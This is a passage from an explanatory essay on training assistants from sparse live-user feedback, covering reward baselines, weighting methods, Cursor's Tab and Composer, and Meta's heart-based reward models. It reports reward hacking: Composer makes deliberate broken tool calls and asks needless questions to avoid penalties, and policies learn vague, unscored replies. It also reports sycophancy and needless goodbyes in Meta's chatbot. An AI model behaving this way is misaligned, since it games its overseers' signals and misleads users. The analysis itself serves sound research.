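and the update favours A. The users and their reactions are the same as before, but the policy moves towards the other answer. In this example, any baseline above 0.12 favours A and any baseline below it favours B. The developer must also apply the baseline only to interactions with a reaction. If silence counts as 0 and the developer subtracts the baseline from every interaction, it cancels out on average, as baselines normally do, and B wins again.

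Subtracting the average observed reward works well here because it raises the score of any answer whose observed reward is above average, however often users react to it. But the average has to be for that request under the current policy. Conversations rarely repeat, so a developer may use a single average for all requests, which can favour the worse answer. Suppose that average is 0.9 because most requests are easy, and that B is now the better answer, worth 0.6, while A is worth 0.2. The contributions are 0.05 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −0.035 for A and 0.30 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.09 for B. Both are negative, and B loses more because more people react to it. A baseline that is too high therefore favours answers that draw few reactions, while one that is too low has the opposite effect.

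### When silence depends on the user's opinion

The users who react to a response often aren't a fair sample of everyone who received it, contrary to the assumption so far. Suppose that out of 100 users, 10 thank the assistant, 5 complain and 85 say nothing. Perhaps 90 users are pleased but only one in nine says so, while half of the 10 displeased users complain. The true average reward would then be +0.8. Or perhaps only 20 users are pleased and half of them say so, while one in 16 of the 80 displeased users complains. The true average would then be −0.6. The developer sees the same 15 reactions in both cases, and a million more users would produce the same proportions. The developer can't recover the true average without a further assumption or another source of data, such as how often displeased users complain.

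Training only requires rewards that rank responses correctly. Suppose a share v of users are pleased with a response, and pleased and displeased users react with probabilities p and d. If silence counts as 0, the average recorded reward is v × p − (1 − v) × d, which rises with v. As long as p and d are the same for every response, the update therefore favours the response that pleases more users, even if displeased users are ten times as likely to react.

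That argument treats every user as either pleased or displeased. People probably also react more when they feel strongly, and this can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose answer A leaves everyone mildly satisfied, with a true value of 0.5, and nobody reacts. Answer B delights 20% of users, annoys 10% and leaves the rest indifferent, so its true value is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If only the delighted and annoyed users react, the average recorded reward is 0 for A and 0.1 for B, and training favours the worse answer.

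Griot and colleagues suspect that their physicians behaved this way and said nothing when a response was merely "good enough". Of the 18 comments that accompanied ratings in the pilot, 13 explained a negative rating. Their suspicion is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern of ratings and didn't ask the silent physicians.

Unhappy users may also stop reacting because they leave. Nam and colleagues found that programmers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant at all in the next (the correlation between sentiment and returning was 0.15). Users who leave no longer complain, so complaints can become rarer even if the assistant doesn't improve.

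Clearer evidence that people stay silent more often on hard cases comes from annotators. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) analyses data in which ten people categorised about 3,000 consumer complaints and could decline to answer. They answered 97.2% of the time on the tenth of complaints that a classifier was most certain about, and 82.7% on the tenth it was least certain about. Users of an assistant may well do the same when they can't tell whether an answer is right, which would give the developer the least feedback on the answers that most need checking.

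### Responses that avoid being scored

A policy can also learn to give responses that draw no reaction. Training favours such responses whenever trying to help has a negative average reward, which is possible even for a good assistant. Suppose an assistant succeeds 80% of the time, 5% of satisfied users thank it, and 40% of dissatisfied users complain. Its average reward is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.40 = −0.04, while a vague reply that nobody reacts to gets 0. The scheduling assistant could avoid reactions by classifying difficult emails as unrelated to scheduling.

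Dropping silent interactions from the data doesn't close this loophole. The vague reply then gets no direct update, but each complaint about a real attempt makes that attempt less likely, and some of the lost probability shifts to the vague reply. A coding agent can also break the process that produces the reward, as Cursor's Composer did by making broken tool calls.

### What to record when nobody reacts

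A developer can treat a silent interaction as neutral, as a rejection, as missing, or as if it had received a reward predicted by another model. Here is what each choice does with the original answers A and B, worth 0.6 and 0.2:

| What silence counts as | Average for A | Average for B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | B |
| A rejection, −1 | −0.92 | −0.64 | B |
| Missing, with the average observed reward subtracted from the rest | +0.017 | −0.017 | A |
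| An accurate prediction of the user's verdict | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |

Counting silence as rejection makes the problem much worse here. The gap in favour of B grows from 0.03 to 0.28, because nearly all of A's satisfied users now count against it. Counting silence as rejection makes more sense when people have to do something visible to use the output. In code completion, for example, a programmer who wants the suggested code will normally press a key to insert it.

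RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) follows this rule in a system modelled on Cursor's Tab. RLinf is a software framework for reinforcement learning, and its developers modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report what programmers did with each suggestion. It reports an acceptance if the programmer presses Tab, and a rejection if they do something else or 10 seconds pass. The rule therefore treats a programmer who is still reading a suggestion, or has stepped away, the same as one who dislikes it. It probably also favours short suggestions, because people can check those within the time limit.

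RLinf hasn't shown whether these errors matter in practice, because its experiment used no real programmers. Instead, a language model scored each completion from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average score on new problems from 4.5 to 6.9, but every completion got a score, so the 10-second rule was never used.

Other signals never indicate disapproval. A user can copy an answer or give it a heart, but may do neither for many reasons. Han and colleagues, who count a missing heart as 0, found that their reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a heart. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, and they relied on a separate safety reward to offset the problem.

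*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models on signals such as whether a user copies an answer. It assumes that users copy an answer only if they like it and are in the habit of acting on such answers. People may copy a good factual answer into their notes, for example, but rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoy it. One network estimates the probability that the user likes the answer, and another estimates the probability that they would copy it if they did. If these estimates are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability that the user doesn't copy the answer is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the probability that they like it but don't copy it is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. A user who didn't copy the answer therefore has a 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%, chance of having liked it. ImplicitRM trains the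 reward model on this probability, where a simpler method would use 0.

To test ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues took three public sets of explicit ratings and hid some of the positive ones. Reward models that counted silence as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings. Those trained with ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%, slightly more than the best of the 15 other methods they tried. ImplicitRM's advantage over counting silence as dislike was largest when few satisfied users acted. On one dataset, it was about 65 percentage points when 10% of satisfied users acted and 10 points when 90% did. Language models trained with ImplicitRM's rewards also did better on three safety tests.

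Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM is unbiased, but only if its estimates of what silent users think are correct. The data alone can't guarantee this. If 30% of users copy an answer, perhaps 60% like it and half of those copy it, or perhaps 30% like it and all of them copy it. Something other than the data has to decide between these explanations, such as the structure of the two networks. The simulations suggest that the method's estimates are often good, but real users' silence may not follow the rule that Wang and colleagues used to hide the ratings.

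### Weighting reactions by how rare they are

If users can express both approval and disapproval, a developer can estimate coverage much more easily than flip rates. The logs record whether each response drew a reaction, so the developer can count reactions or train a classifier to predict them. Inverse-probability weighting then divides each observed reward by the estimated probability of observing it. A reaction to answer A, which 5% of users react to, counts 20 times, and a reaction to answer B counts 3.3 times. The average for A is then 0.05 × 0.6 / 0.05 = 0.6, and the average for B is 0.2, so the update favours A.

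Weighting also makes the reward noisier. For answer A, the weighted reward is +20 or −20 for one user in 20 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 19.6, compared with 0.64 if every user reacted. If the estimated coverage is wrong, the estimated value is wrong by the same factor. A developer who believes that 10% of users react to A, when only 5% do, will value it at 0.3 instead of 0.6.

Doubly robust estimation reduces both problems by starting from a prediction. A reward model first predicts a reward, q, for every response, and the observed reactions then correct its errors. The reward used for training is

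q + (o / c) × (r − q).

Suppose the model predicts 0.4 for answer A. A silent user adds 0.4. A pleased user who reacts adds 0.4 + 20 × 0.6 = 12.4, and a displeased one adds 0.4 + 20 × (−1.4) = −27.6. The average over all users is 0.6, the true value, even though the prediction was wrong. The method is called doubly robust because the average is right if either the predictions or the coverage estimates are right. If both are wrong, the average is wrong too. For example, a prediction of 0.4 and an assumed coverage of 10% give 0.5 instead of 0.6.

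In this example, the doubly robust reward has a variance of about 13.6. Even a perfect prediction of A's average would only lower it to 12.8, because individual users still differ in whether they are pleased. Reducing it further requires information about each user's opinion, such as what they did next.

### Using other signals to fill the gaps

*A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) introduces HyPeR, a method that combines a reward that is often missing with secondary signals that are always available. In a video service, the missing reward might be a star rating, and the secondary signals might be clicks and viewing time. HyPeR learns from logs produced by an older policy, so it also multiplies the terms that use logged outcomes by the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one.

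Leaving out that ratio, HyPeR's reward has three parts:

q(x, a) + [ q(x, a, s) − q(x, a) ] + (o / c(x)) × [ r − q(x, a, s) ]

Here q(x, a) is a prediction based on the context and action, and q(x, a, s) is a second prediction that also uses the secondary signals, s. Suppose the scheduling assistant moves a meeting and the first prediction is 0.5. The user then opens the calendar and changes the meeting by hand, so the second prediction is −0.6. If the user says nothing, the reward is 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6, so the assistant still learns something from a silent interaction. If the user complains and coverage is 20%, the reward is −0.6 + 5 × (−1 + 0.6) = −2.6.

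Takehi and colleagues prove that the average update is correct if the coverage figures are right and the old policy had some chance of trying each action. The secondary signals can't bias it, because the observed rewards correct any mistakes in the second prediction. They reduce the noise if the second prediction is more accurate than the first. The researchers also found that giving the secondary signals extra weight could improve the policy. This introduces some bias, but with little data the reduction in noise can outweigh it.

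The researchers tested HyPeR on synthetic data and on KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 people watched nearly all of the same 3,317 short videos. On KuaiRec, the target was the share of each video a person watched, and by default the researchers hid it in 80% of cases. HyPeR did much better than methods that used only the observed targets or only the secondary signals. Tuning the weight on the secondary signals improved results further, particularly when few targets were observed or the training set was small. On the synthetic data, adding weight to the secondary signals sometimes raised the target reward itself when few targets were observed.

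The KuaiRec test was favourable because two of the four secondary signals were calculated from the hidden target. They showed whether the person had watched less than half of the video or at least twice its length. Ordinary signals, such as whether someone edited a calendar, would probably reveal less about the target. The researchers also hid the target at random, with the same probability for everyone, so the experiments test scarce feedback but not selective feedback.

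HyPeR's main assumption is that coverage depends only on the context, but in the example it also depends on whether the answer is A or B. If the policy gives both answers equally often, the average coverage for that request is 17.5%. Dividing by that average turns 0.03 and 0.06 into 0.17 and 0.34, so B still scores higher. Estimating coverage separately for each kind of response would correct the order, but it wouldn't help if silence depends on what the user thinks, or if nobody ever reacts to a certain kind of response, since there would be no reactions to weight.

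In those cases the developer needs some rewards that don't depend on whether the user chooses to react. For example, an auditor could check what happened in a random 1% of interactions, including silent ones. Every interaction then has the same known chance of being audited, whether the user was satisfied or dissatisfied and whether the reply was vague or helpful. HyPeR could treat the audited outcome as the target and users' reactions, including their silence, as secondary signals. Because only 1% of interactions are audited, the difference between each audited outcome and its prediction would be multiplied by 100, so the predictions would have to be good to keep the noise manageable.

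## Two ways to train on live users: directly, and through a reward model

A company can train an assistant on users' reactions in two ways. It can use each reaction directly in the policy-gradient update, or it can first train a reward model to predict how users would react to a response, then train the assistant on those predictions. Cursor has used the direct method for two coding products, and Meta has used a reward model for its chatbot. The direct method needs a steady flow of reactions to the current version of the assistant. A reward model can work with much rarer reactions because it also scores responses that drew none, but errors in its scores then affect the assistant's training.

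### When Tab should suggest nothing

A wrong suggestion from Tab interrupts a programmer's work, so Tab has to learn when to suggest nothing as well as what to suggest. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a separate model to decide when to show a suggestion. The model computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's best guess is that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion. Cursor instead used a policy gradient to train Tab itself not to make suggestions that users were likely to reject.

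In Cursor's simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing if p is above 25%. With a 40% chance of acceptance the average reward is +0.15, and with a 10% chance it is −0.15. If Tab shows each suggestion half the time and the step size is 0.1, the score for showing it rises by an average of 0.00375 per request in the first case and falls by the same amount in the second.

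A developer can get any other threshold, t, by using a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. A threshold of 25% treats one accepted suggestion as worth the distraction of three rejected ones. Acceptances and rejections can't show whether that is the right trade, so the developer has to decide.

These rewards are the same as giving 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, then subtracting 0.25 whenever Tab shows a suggestion. An ordinary baseline would also apply when Tab shows nothing, so it would not change the average update. The developer deliberately exempts showing nothing from the subtraction, which pushes the policy towards that action unless a suggestion is good enough.

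Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for the possibility of jumping to another part of the code and suggesting more there. If size didn't count, Tab could probably get a high reward by suggesting little more than closing brackets.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, but reject 49 instead of 70. Cursor doesn't publish the accept rate itself, so the size of the drop in rejections is uncertain.

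### Why each step needs fresh data

Training on old reactions can overcorrect a policy. Suppose users accept a certain kind of suggestion 10% of the time, and several updates have mostly corrected the mistake of showing it too often, reducing how often Tab shows it from 50% of the time to 10%. With fresh data and a step size of 0.1, the score for showing it would fall by an average of 0.00135 per request. With the old data it would fall by 0.00675, five times as much, because the suggestion still appears in half of the old records.

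Reweighting the old data would remove the excess, but Cursor replaces the data every 1.5 to 2 hours instead. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles about 25 to 33 million requests in that time. The hospital assistant in Brussels got 47 ratings in a month, so its developers could hardly have used the same method.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor extended Tab's method to it. Composer gets most of its training in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a computer closely, but simulating the person who directs the agent is much harder, and errors in the simulated user carry over into training. Training on live use avoids these errors.

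In each cycle, software in the editor first records what users do. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version of the model, converts them into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data comes entirely or almost entirely from the version that Cursor is updating.

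Jackson and colleagues write that the reward is noisy and that they need large batches to see progress. This matches the estimate in the previous section, where missing and misread reactions both multiply the number of interactions needed. A task for Composer may also involve dozens of edits and commands, and a complaint at the end doesn't identify which of them went wrong.

Cursor ran an A/B test, assigning users to different versions of Composer 1.5 and comparing the results. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no error bars, sample sizes or starting levels. It has enough users to detect small differences, but readers can't tell whether these differences are real or due to chance.

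The first two measures may also be close to the reward. The tutorial site Daily Dose of DS gives kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups as examples of what goes into Cursor's reward. If so, the test shows that training improved what it rewarded, which is weaker evidence that programmers benefited. Some of the drop in complaints may be due to the shorter wait, and the share of edits that users keep can rise because the agent stops attempting difficult ones.

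Whether an edit survives is still a better signal than a polite reply. Kongsilp suggests training on what users do instead of what they write, because actions "carry no courtesy" and a customer who politely gives up buys nothing. Actions can also reveal faults that the user couldn't see at first, as when a customer returns an item a week later. The drawback is that this feedback can be delayed. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks and hear from users only every few hours. It also expects that feedback to be clearer, because users will be judging a finished result.

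### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer works by calling tools, such as programs that open files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded interactions in which the tool call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds on 20% of a certain kind of task. A real attempt then averages −0.6, while a broken call in effect gets 0. On an easier task with a 90% success rate, a real attempt averages +0.8, so training favours broken calls only on the hard tasks. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the update would produce this pattern even if the model didn't plan it, and the same can happen with any response that isn't scored.

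Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, the same as a failed attempt, a real attempt is the better choice even with a 20% chance of success.

The other failure was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply without a correction.

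Cursor doesn't say what the quirk was, but a baseline that applies only to edits would have this effect. Suppose users keep three equally common kinds of edit 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. An edit's reward is the rate for its kind minus the average for all edits, which starts at 70%, and a question gets 0. The riskiest kind then gets −0.2, so Composer replaces it with questions. That raises the average to 80%, so the middle kind gets −0.1 and Composer replaces it too. Composer ends up making only the safest edits, even though users would have kept 70% of the middle kind.

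Cursor noticed the decline because it was monitoring how often Composer made edits, and it changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. Its account doesn't include the new formula.

*Deep Personalization* (2026) anticipates a similar problem in Coco, an assistant that watches what someone does on a computer and decides when to offer help. Coco gets a reward of 1 when the user engages with its help and 0 when the user rejects it. Training on those rewards alone could teach it to offer help less often, which would also leave it with less feedback. Coco's developers therefore look at what the user does after Coco stays silent, and count the silence as a mistake if the user's behaviour suggests that help would have been useful. They acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the user wanted help.

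### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there may be nothing else to compare the score with. Real users are trying to get work done and will notice if the assistant doesn't help. Cursor therefore treats each attempted hack as a bug report on its reward. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

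A developer mostly needs to establish that condition, and both of Composer's failures occurred because the reward didn't meet it. Programmers were presumably unhappy about broken tool calls and needless questions, but their unhappiness wasn't included in the reward. Cursor found the problem with the questions by tracking a metric that wasn't part of the reward. Real users do help here, because a developer can search live data for complaints that aren't reflected in the reward.

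Users can only help with faults that they notice and dislike. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the small number of users who tested the April 2025 ChatGPT update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. Users are more likely to spot a fault in code than in conversation, because code often fails visibly, though a programmer may not discover a security hole for months.

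### Predicting which messages get hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot leave hearts on about 0.1% of its messages, so training directly on hearts would require a very large number of conversations for each update. Han and colleagues instead trained a reward model to estimate how likely a response was to get a heart.

They chose hearts after comparing them with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Of the three, hearts had the strongest positive correlation with whether new users were still active in their second week, after controlling for factors such as how many messages they had sent on the first day. This is modest evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction, since sociable people may leave more hearts and keep using a chatbot however good its answers are.

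The training data consisted of a million examples, each with up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message and the chatbot's response. The researchers chose the examples so that 10% of the responses had a heart. At the normal rate, collecting those 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million messages. The 900,000 responses without a heart got the label 0. Oversampling hearts inflates the predicted probabilities but should leave the order of the responses much the same.

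On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model had an AUROC of 0.85, which means that a random message with a heart has an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random message without one. But the two messages usually come from different conversations, so the reward model could do well by giving higher scores to any message in a friendly chat that is about to end. To train a chatbot, it has to compare different responses to the same user message.

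Han and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which annotators had chosen the better of two responses. They trained one reward model on the pairs and another on single responses labelled as chosen or rejected, and the second was only 3% less accurate at picking the better response. This suggests that a reward model can be trained without paired responses. However, annotators had judged every response in that dataset, so the experiment didn't test the effect of labelling silence as 0.

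The researchers also checked whether the reward model could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. They used it to score responses to the same 10,000 prompts from each of ten versions that they had not trained to attract hearts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the heart rate that Meta had measured in A/B tests. With only ten versions, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation.

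Meta could therefore use the reward model to predict whether a new version would get fewer hearts, but that doesn't make it safe to train on. The ten versions had not learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, but a chatbot trained to score higher on it could learn to. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for improving tone.

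### What training for hearts changed

Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. All three versions used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

Han and colleagues trained the model with a best-of-four method instead of REINFORCE. The model wrote four responses to a prompt, and the update used the one with the highest score. In its plain form, this method depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the model ends half of its responses with a warm farewell and half with a question, and the reward model scores farewells very slightly higher. At least one of the four responses will contain a farewell about 94% of the time, and the model will then learn from a farewell. With REINFORCE, a tiny difference in reward would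 have had a tiny effect. Han and colleagues limited such effects with a penalty for moving away from the original model and with the other two rewards.

They then compared the three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each:

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
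| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the actual rate did, though both figures are within the test's margin of error.

The smaller gain, 9.7%, is less certain than its p-value implies. A million prompts at a rate of 0.1% yield about 1,000 hearts, so the gain is only about 97 more hearts. Han and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.034 by treating every prompt as independent, but one person may send many prompts, and some people leave hearts far more readily than others. If this doubled the variance, the p-value would be about 0.13. The 28% gain would still be clearly significant.

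Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model learned from comparisons, so only differences between its scores are meaningful. On the usual scale for such models, a gap of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the more helpful response about 56% of the time. If that scale applies here, the higher weight reduced helpfulness noticeably, but by less than "16%" suggests.

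The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. Both trained versions also tended to end conversations, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the heart reward. In one example, the version with a weight of 0.1 answered a greeting with a goodbye. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said "bye" turn after turn when the user's messages were unclear.

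In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Users often give a heart when they are satisfied and about to leave, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. The reward model learned this correlation, and the chatbot trained with it then said goodbye to users who weren't leaving.

Meta limited the problem by trying different weights and choosing a moderate one. Han and colleagues suggest it might be better to reward predicted hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score. Requiring a minimum score would prevent charm from making up for an unhelpful answer, as it can under a weighted sum, but a response that met the minimum could still be needlessly effusive.

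### Meta's character chatbots

A later project at Meta used predicted reactions more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. The main reward came from annotators, who compared pairs of responses. The researchers also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including hearts, thumbs ratings and whether the user would write again within 10 minutes.

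They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward because they were too easy to exploit, and gave four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can score well by recognising the use instead of judging the response.
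- The model relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first bias is that a chatbot trained on thumbs-up asks too few questions, because an answer can be rewarded and a question usually isn't. Composer had the opposite bias and asked too many, since an edit could be penalised and a question couldn't. A question earns roughly zero reward in both cases, so whether training favours asking depends on what the alternative earns.

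Nie and colleagues therefore used only two predictions, whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation, and only to help rank candidate responses for the model to imitate. Training could over-optimise even the annotators' judgements. Version 12 beat its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts when scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, but on only 43.7% when scored by one trained on internal conversations. In the A/B test, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, and use per person fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did increase engagement, though more engagement doesn't necessarily mean that users are better off.

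Fresh data mattered here too. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest version led to 10.6% more use per person than training on prompts from older versions. Reward models also went out of date. One trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of comparisons from that batch but only 57.2% of those from the next (guessing would score 50%).

### Comparing the two routes

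| | Direct, as at Cursor | Through a reward model, as at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1.5 to 2 hours per step for Tab, about 5 hours for Composer | The time needed to collect 100,000 hearts, then one or two days to train the chatbot |
| Density of signal | For Tab, a verdict on nearly every suggestion shown | Hearts on 0.1% of messages, but a predicted reward for every response |
| Exposure of users to experiments | Users receive each new version, possibly several a day | Users receive only finished candidates |
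| Ease of checking | The rule is readable, but there is little time to test each version | Developers can test the reward model on past versions, but can't read what it has learned |

Training directly on live users yields one reaction to one response, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted to a different response. A reward model can score four responses to the same message, which makes it easier to tell whether a response was good or the request was just easy. It can also score responses that are too risky to show anyone. Direct training has to test responses on real customers, and a programmer who uses Composer all day may work with two or three versions of it without knowing.

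Users who are exposed to the chatbot during training can correct a bad reward. Meta's reward model didn't change while the chatbot trained on it, so a farewell would have received the same reward at the end of training as at the start, even if users would have grown tired of it. If Meta had trained directly on hearts, users who were tired of goodbyes could have stopped leaving hearts, and the reward would have fallen at the next update. A developer can get some of the same benefit by retraining the reward model, but either way users have to encounter the problem first.

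The choice between training directly on reactions and using a reward model depends largely on how often users react. Programmers accept or reject nearly everything Tab shows them, so Cursor has little need to predict their reactions. Meta received only one heart per thousand messages, so it had little choice but to predict how users would react. Neither route removes the bias that results when users react more to some kinds of response than to others. In direct training, this bias enters the policy update immediately, while a reward model learns it from the data and applies it to every response.

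### What companies disclose

As of 2026, Cursor and Meta have published the fullest accounts of training on live users. Cursor has described its training cycle and both of Composer's failures, but not Composer's reward formula or how much data its A/B results used. The two Meta papers give more detail about their methods. Han and colleagues publish the reward weights and report several metrics that got worse, and Nie and colleagues explain why they chose not to train directly on predicted reactions.

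Cursor has also used its users' data to train a larger model, Grok 4.5. When it announced the model in July 2026, Cursor wrote that it had trained it jointly with SpaceXAI, on data that included trillions of tokens of Cursor data covering users' interactions with code and software tools. This doesn't establish that users' reactions served as rewards, since a model can also learn by imitating recorded work. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

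Cognition, another maker of coding assistants, writes in an undated post that it uses feedback from production directly to change its training runs. It starts with a metric measured across all users and derives a per-sample reward that should raise that metric. Tab's reward similarly turns a target for the accept rate into a number for each suggestion.

OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that it trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, quotes a company statement that the April update had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its longer account, OpenAI added that the new reward from users' ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. It did not say how heavily it weighted the ratings. OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

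## Learning from what the reply says, not only whether it is positive

Cursor and Meta reduce each reaction to a number before they train on it. That loses little information when the reaction is a keypress or a heart, but people who write a reply often explain what was wrong. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the model answers "YES, water is wet" and the user replies "I said YES or NO only". The user is objecting to the extra words, not the "YES". A reward of −1 would lower the probability of the whole answer, including the "YES", even though the user has described a better one.

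### Five kinds of feedback

Liu and colleagues sort users' replies with a taxonomy that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend proposed in 2024. It has four kinds of negative feedback and one positive kind. Here is how each might look if the scheduling assistant had cancelled a meeting instead of moving it, or, in the last row, had moved it correctly:

| Kind of feedback | Example | What a developer can learn from it |
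|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Please put Tuesday's meeting on Thursday." | The first attempt missed the request, and here it is in clearer words |
| Correction | "No, I wanted it moved." | What was wrong and what to do instead |
| Pointing out an error | "That's not right." | Only that something was wrong |
| Asking for clarification | "Which meeting did you cancel?" | What the answer left out |
| Praise | "Great, thanks." | The user approves, but not of what in particular |

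Feedback has no sharp boundary, so estimates of how common it is depend heavily on the definition. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback, since the first plot evidently didn't satisfy the user. But under the Qwen Team's rules for coding conversations, a preference the user states for the first time is neutral.

### How often users give feedback, and how well software finds it

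Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of conversations. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, people were mostly trying out and comparing models. In WildChat, people used GPT models for everyday tasks and got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations. When two of them labelled the same conversations, they agreed fairly well on which messages were feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

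In the paper's count, 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat contained feedback. From the fifth message on, the counts were 24 of 25 in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat. I would not rely on the exact shares, because the averages in the paper's classification results imply that only about a quarter of the messages contained feedback.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) did a larger count in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, using GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat. About 36% of follow-up messages were new attempts at the same request with some feedback, and fewer than 2% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback. In both studies, late messages were mostly feedback and praise was rare. This is probably partly due to selection, since users who got what they wanted have less reason to send a sixth message.

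Software was poor at finding this feedback. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations with instructions and examples, and it found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback (its recall). Of the messages it flagged, 61.1% contained feedback (its precision). Flagging messages at random would have been slightly more precise, because 67% of the messages in this test contained feedback. On short excerpts that ended with the feedback, recall rose to 69.2%. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and a current one would presumably do better, but much of the research on learning from conversations used detectors of about this quality.

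### Praise for the wrong answers

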